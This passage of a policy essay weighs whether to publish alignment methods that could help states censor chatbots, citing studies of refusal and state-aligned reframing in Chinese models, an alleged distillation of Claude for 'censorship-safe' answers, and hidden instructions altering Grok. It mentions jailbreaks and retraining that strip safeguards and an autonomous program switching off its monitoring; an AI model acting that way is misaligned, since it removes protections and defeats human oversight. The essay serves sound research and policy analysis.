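Alignment researchers can sometimes offer a countermeasure too. As Ball and Hackemann point out, people can reverse changes made late in a model's training by training it further, or get round them with jailbreaks. The team could publish a way to undo its method along with the method itself, but someone could then remove the hospital's safeguards as easily as the censor's restrictions. Retraining also requires a copy of the model's weights (the numbers set during training), which people who use a chatbot through a website don't have. Psiphon could change its servers for its users,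 but only the company that censored a state-approved chatbot can change the model for the people who use it.

### What outsiders can see

Researchers can measure a firewall by sending it traffic. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that restrictions in AI models are harder to observe than deleted posts, because outsiders can find and count the posts, but only the user who asked a question sees the refusal.

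Researchers can still test the models directly. Liu and colleagues gave ten models the same requests and changed only the setting, using China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Chinese models refused more often when the request concerned China. They also refused to help organise people more often than they refused to help express an opinion, even if the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Unlike much firewall research, this work doesn't need a computer in China, because anyone can download many of these models.

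Refusals are the easy part to measure. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine models that interpret images, mostly with pictures of politically sensitive subjects. Two AI judges checked whether each of 21,708 answers advanced the Chinese government's account. Over four successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen, refusals became less common overall, while answers that repeated the official account became more common each time:

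| Version | Advanced the government's account | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 21.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 33.0% | 4.6% |

Some answers described tanks near Tiananmen Square as a military parade. A program that searched for typical refusal phrases caught 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the answers that advanced the official account. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in text. DeepSeek returned an error or an empty answer for only 12 of 646 sensitive topics, but the paper found substantial evidence of subtler suppression.

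The Qwen figures don't show which training method caused the change, or whether that method came from a published paper. The versions also differ in size, and the last has a different architecture. With only four versions, even a perfect trend has a *p*-value of 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05, because two of the 24 possible orders are a steady rise or a steady fall.

Auditors can narrow down the cause a little by comparing a hosted chatbot with a downloaded copy. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research on DeepSeek's R1 in which the restrictions carried over to other models trained on its answers. This suggests that the restrictions came from R1's training and not only from a filter on the website. But many training methods could produce the same behaviour. Firewall researchers can check whether a gap closed soon after a paper described it. The team with the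 invented method would have nothing so specific to watch, so it might never find out whether its papers had helped a censor.

### Skilled laboratories on both sides

The usual resource argument assumes that the censor has many engineers and tool developers have few. In AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba could probably find a new method by themselves, but Google and Anthropic could too, so none of them would learn much from its publication.

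Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of readers who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it. The effect of a paper on a reader is roughly the chance that they could apply it once published, minus the chance that they would have found it anyway. With invented figures:

| Reader | Could apply it | Would find it anyway | Effect of the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
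| Mid-sized AI developer | 70% | 15% | 55 points |
| Ministry with no AI engineers | 5% | 0% | 5 points |

The mid-sized developer might supply hospitals or work for a smaller authoritarian state. Ball and Hackemann mention reports that governments in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran have intervened in AI models or tried to build ones that fit their politics. A paper may therefore matter least in China, even if China is the only country its team worries about.

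But a laboratory that could find a method on its own may still prefer to take it from someone else. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used fraudulent accounts to hold more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude. In some, it had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Anthropic supports export controls on China, so it has an interest in making this accusation, and it published none of the political prompts.

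If Anthropic is right, even strong laboratories save work by borrowing from others, and a paper could speed them up. The episode also suggests that secrecy has limits. DeepSeek didn't need a paper to get training material because it could query Claude, even though Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China.

### Users who can't switch

When a firewall blocks a tool, its users notice and can try another. Ball and Hackemann argue that even perfect information about a model's bias is of little use to people who have no other model to choose, so they want to preserve competition among many models. Western chatbots aren't available in China, but someone with a working proxy may still reach one if the company accepts the account. Circumvention tools therefore restore some of the choice that a censored chatbot removes.

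A bigger problem is that users may not know they need to switch. As Yang and colleagues point out, users can at least see from a refusal that something is missing, while a fluent answer with the official account gives them no such warning. Switching may not fully solve the problem either, since the two non-Chinese models in their study advanced the Chinese government's account in 1.6% of answers to English prompts and 6.4% of answers to Chinese ones. Ball and Hackemann attribute such behaviour in Western models to training text that Chinese censorship has already shaped.

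A model's restrictions can also spread beyond the censor's own country. China's firewall mostly affects people whose traffic crosses it, but Liu and colleagues observe that restrictions trained into a model's weights go with every copy. A company in Brazil that builds a product on Qwen could pass them on without knowing. Downloadable models give skilled users something they can inspect and retrain, which a firewall doesn't, but most people who use a finished product won't do either.

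### Accidents that would harm everyone

The differences so far mostly count against publishing, but alignment research can also benefit people who never use AI, which counts in favour of publishing it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who warned that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. A method that makes powerful models obey more reliably might prevent an accident that would otherwise hurt people in every country, including those with censored chatbots, whereas a paper on Shadowsocks offers no comparable benefit.

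This changes which readers a researcher should want. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest in an appendix that their framework could also cover accidents, with careless developers in place of attackers. Unlike an attacker, a careless developer is someone who should read a paper on safety. If DeepSeek were careless, using the invented paper would make its models both safer and better at censorship.

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, safety locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that both countries gained from preventing accidental escalation, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets.

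The precedent supports sharing only up to a point, because alignment techniques can make an AI product more capable, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's preferences. The locks presumably strengthened Soviet leaders' control over their own weapons, which Americans had reason to welcome, but an obedient chatbot strengthens a government's control over what its citizens read. Bucknall and colleagues assessed four kinds of joint safety research and found the least risk in ways to verify claims about AI systems and in shared protocols, but the invented method belongs to neither kind.

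Almost any alignment paper could also claim to prevent accidents, so that claim alone isn't enough to decide which papers are worth publishing. The team's test on a hospital's dosing policy is good evidence about dosing errors but weak evidence that the method would stop an autonomous program from switching off its monitoring. Researchers who rely on this argument should name the accident they expect to prevent and test the method on something close to it.

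### The debate over interpretability

Alignment researchers have argued about publication, mostly out of fear that safety work would speed up AI development. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, discussed research into how neural networks compute their answers. This research might help people detect a deceptive model, but it might also help them build a stronger one. Hobbhahn and Chan found no general answer, but they recommended publishing low-risk work widely and showing high-risk work to a few trusted people and organisations first. They also expected a few decisions to account for most of the impact, so five harmless publications wouldn't prove that the next one was safe.

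The researchers they consulted disagreed:

- Nate Soares wanted a large community that shared results internally, kept them from outsiders and promised not to use them to make AI more capable.
- Neel Nanda thought that choosing the right research mattered more than deciding what to publish. If work could directly cause harm once published, it was mostly not worth doing.
- Stephen Casper doubted that interpretability was the right place to focus, since RLHF was already changing the world. He added that making a model easier to interpret often makes it perform worse.

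People disagree about whether interpretability research has made models more capable. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* says that several authors have credited interpretability with advances, but knows of none that led to real gains in capability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that sustained study of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another, has led to many fundamental improvements. They disagree partly about what counts as interpretability, because the second includes informal analysis by engineers trying to improve their models. Neither settles what a future breakthrough would do, though Hobbhahn and Chan thought that better tools would probably help both safety and capability.

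Sharing work within a trusted group makes sense if the main danger is a race between companies, since members can promise not to use it competitively. It makes less sense for the invented paper. A group that excluded every company subject to censorship rules would also exclude developers whose accidents could harm everyone. Such a group would be hard to maintain, because American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Secrecy would also slow the method's improvement. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post quoted the argument that interpretability tools improve through thousands of small changes by their users, and the same is probably true of training methods.

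### What laboratories already withhold

Companies make many of the decisions about openness that university researchers may debate. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six universities. It found that the companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, the kind of work the invented paper represents.

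Google DeepMind has become more restrictive about publishing. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company was vetting papers more strictly, citing interviews with seven current and former scientists. *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025) adds that the new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company had grown especially wary of helping competitors or making its Gemini models look bad. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs* (2026) reports that DeepMind went from about 12 research staff arriving for each one who left to about two over the period when it tightened its rules. The overlap in time is weak evidence that the rules drove people away.

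The situation at other companies is less clear. *On closed-door AI safety research* relies partly on conversations with a few insiders. A former OpenAI policy researcher said it had become harder to publish, especially research that identifies a problem without offering a solution. Two Anthropic researchers said that staff could publish fairly freely but considered whether it was worth the effort. According to the essay, most unpublished safety work probably stays internal for ordinary reasons such as lack of time.

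Companies also try to control what outsiders publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over evaluators' publications because of concerns about trade secrets. Many younger companies publish little themselves. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) reports that more than half of 317 AI start-ups valued at over $1 billion had never led a scientific paper, although the underlying study left out blog posts and technical reports.

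None of these reports gives fear of censorship as a reason for secrecy. If companies began to cite it, outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether a laboratory was protecting Chinese readers or a commercial lead. A university team has less to gain commercially, so its explanation would be easier to believe.

### The case for staying open

The opposing view is that researchers should publish alignment methods by default, because governments can already censor chatbots with simple methods. If that is true, keeping a better method secret would deprive hospitals of it and barely hinder censors.

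There is good evidence that crude control is easy. Ball and Hackemann judge that hidden instructions need little expertise and almost no computing power. Elon Musk's company apparently used them to change the politics of its Grok chatbot. Huawei reported near-perfect results on plain political questions without the invented method. Censorship also doesn't have to stop everyone. Liu and colleagues cite research on the Chinese internet which found that small obstacles deter many users, even when determined ones can get past them.

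The evidence is weaker for finer control. Some of the changes to Grok's instructions also led it to praise Hitler, so easy methods can have unwanted effects. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refused some political criticism that posed little risk of organised protest, even though the models could distinguish criticism from organised protest. Earlier research suggests that China's censors often tolerate criticism, which can alert leaders to local problems, and concentrate on communication that could bring people onto the streets. A method that makes models follow written policies more exactly could help a developer draw the same distinction. Users might then read more criticism of officials but get less help with organising a protest.

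The Qwen results can support either side. A keyword filter can block an answer, but it can't write a fluent one that calls a detention camp a training centre. Producing such an answer seems to require control over training, which better alignment methods could improve. But Alibaba produced the version with the 33% rate using methods it already had. Nobody knows how much published alignment research contributed to that version, or how much the next paper would add.

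Openness is therefore easier to defend for a paper on simple refusals than for one like the invented team's, on following complicated policies. The team could test the argument on its own method before publishing. It could write a harmless policy with the same structure as a political one, such as allowing any criticism of a chess federation but refusing to help organise a chess tournament, and compare how reliably the new method and a plain hidden instruction enforce it. If the instruction alone worked 97% of the time, the paper would help a censor little. If it worked 60% of the time and the new method 97%, the team could no longer say that simple methods already suffice.
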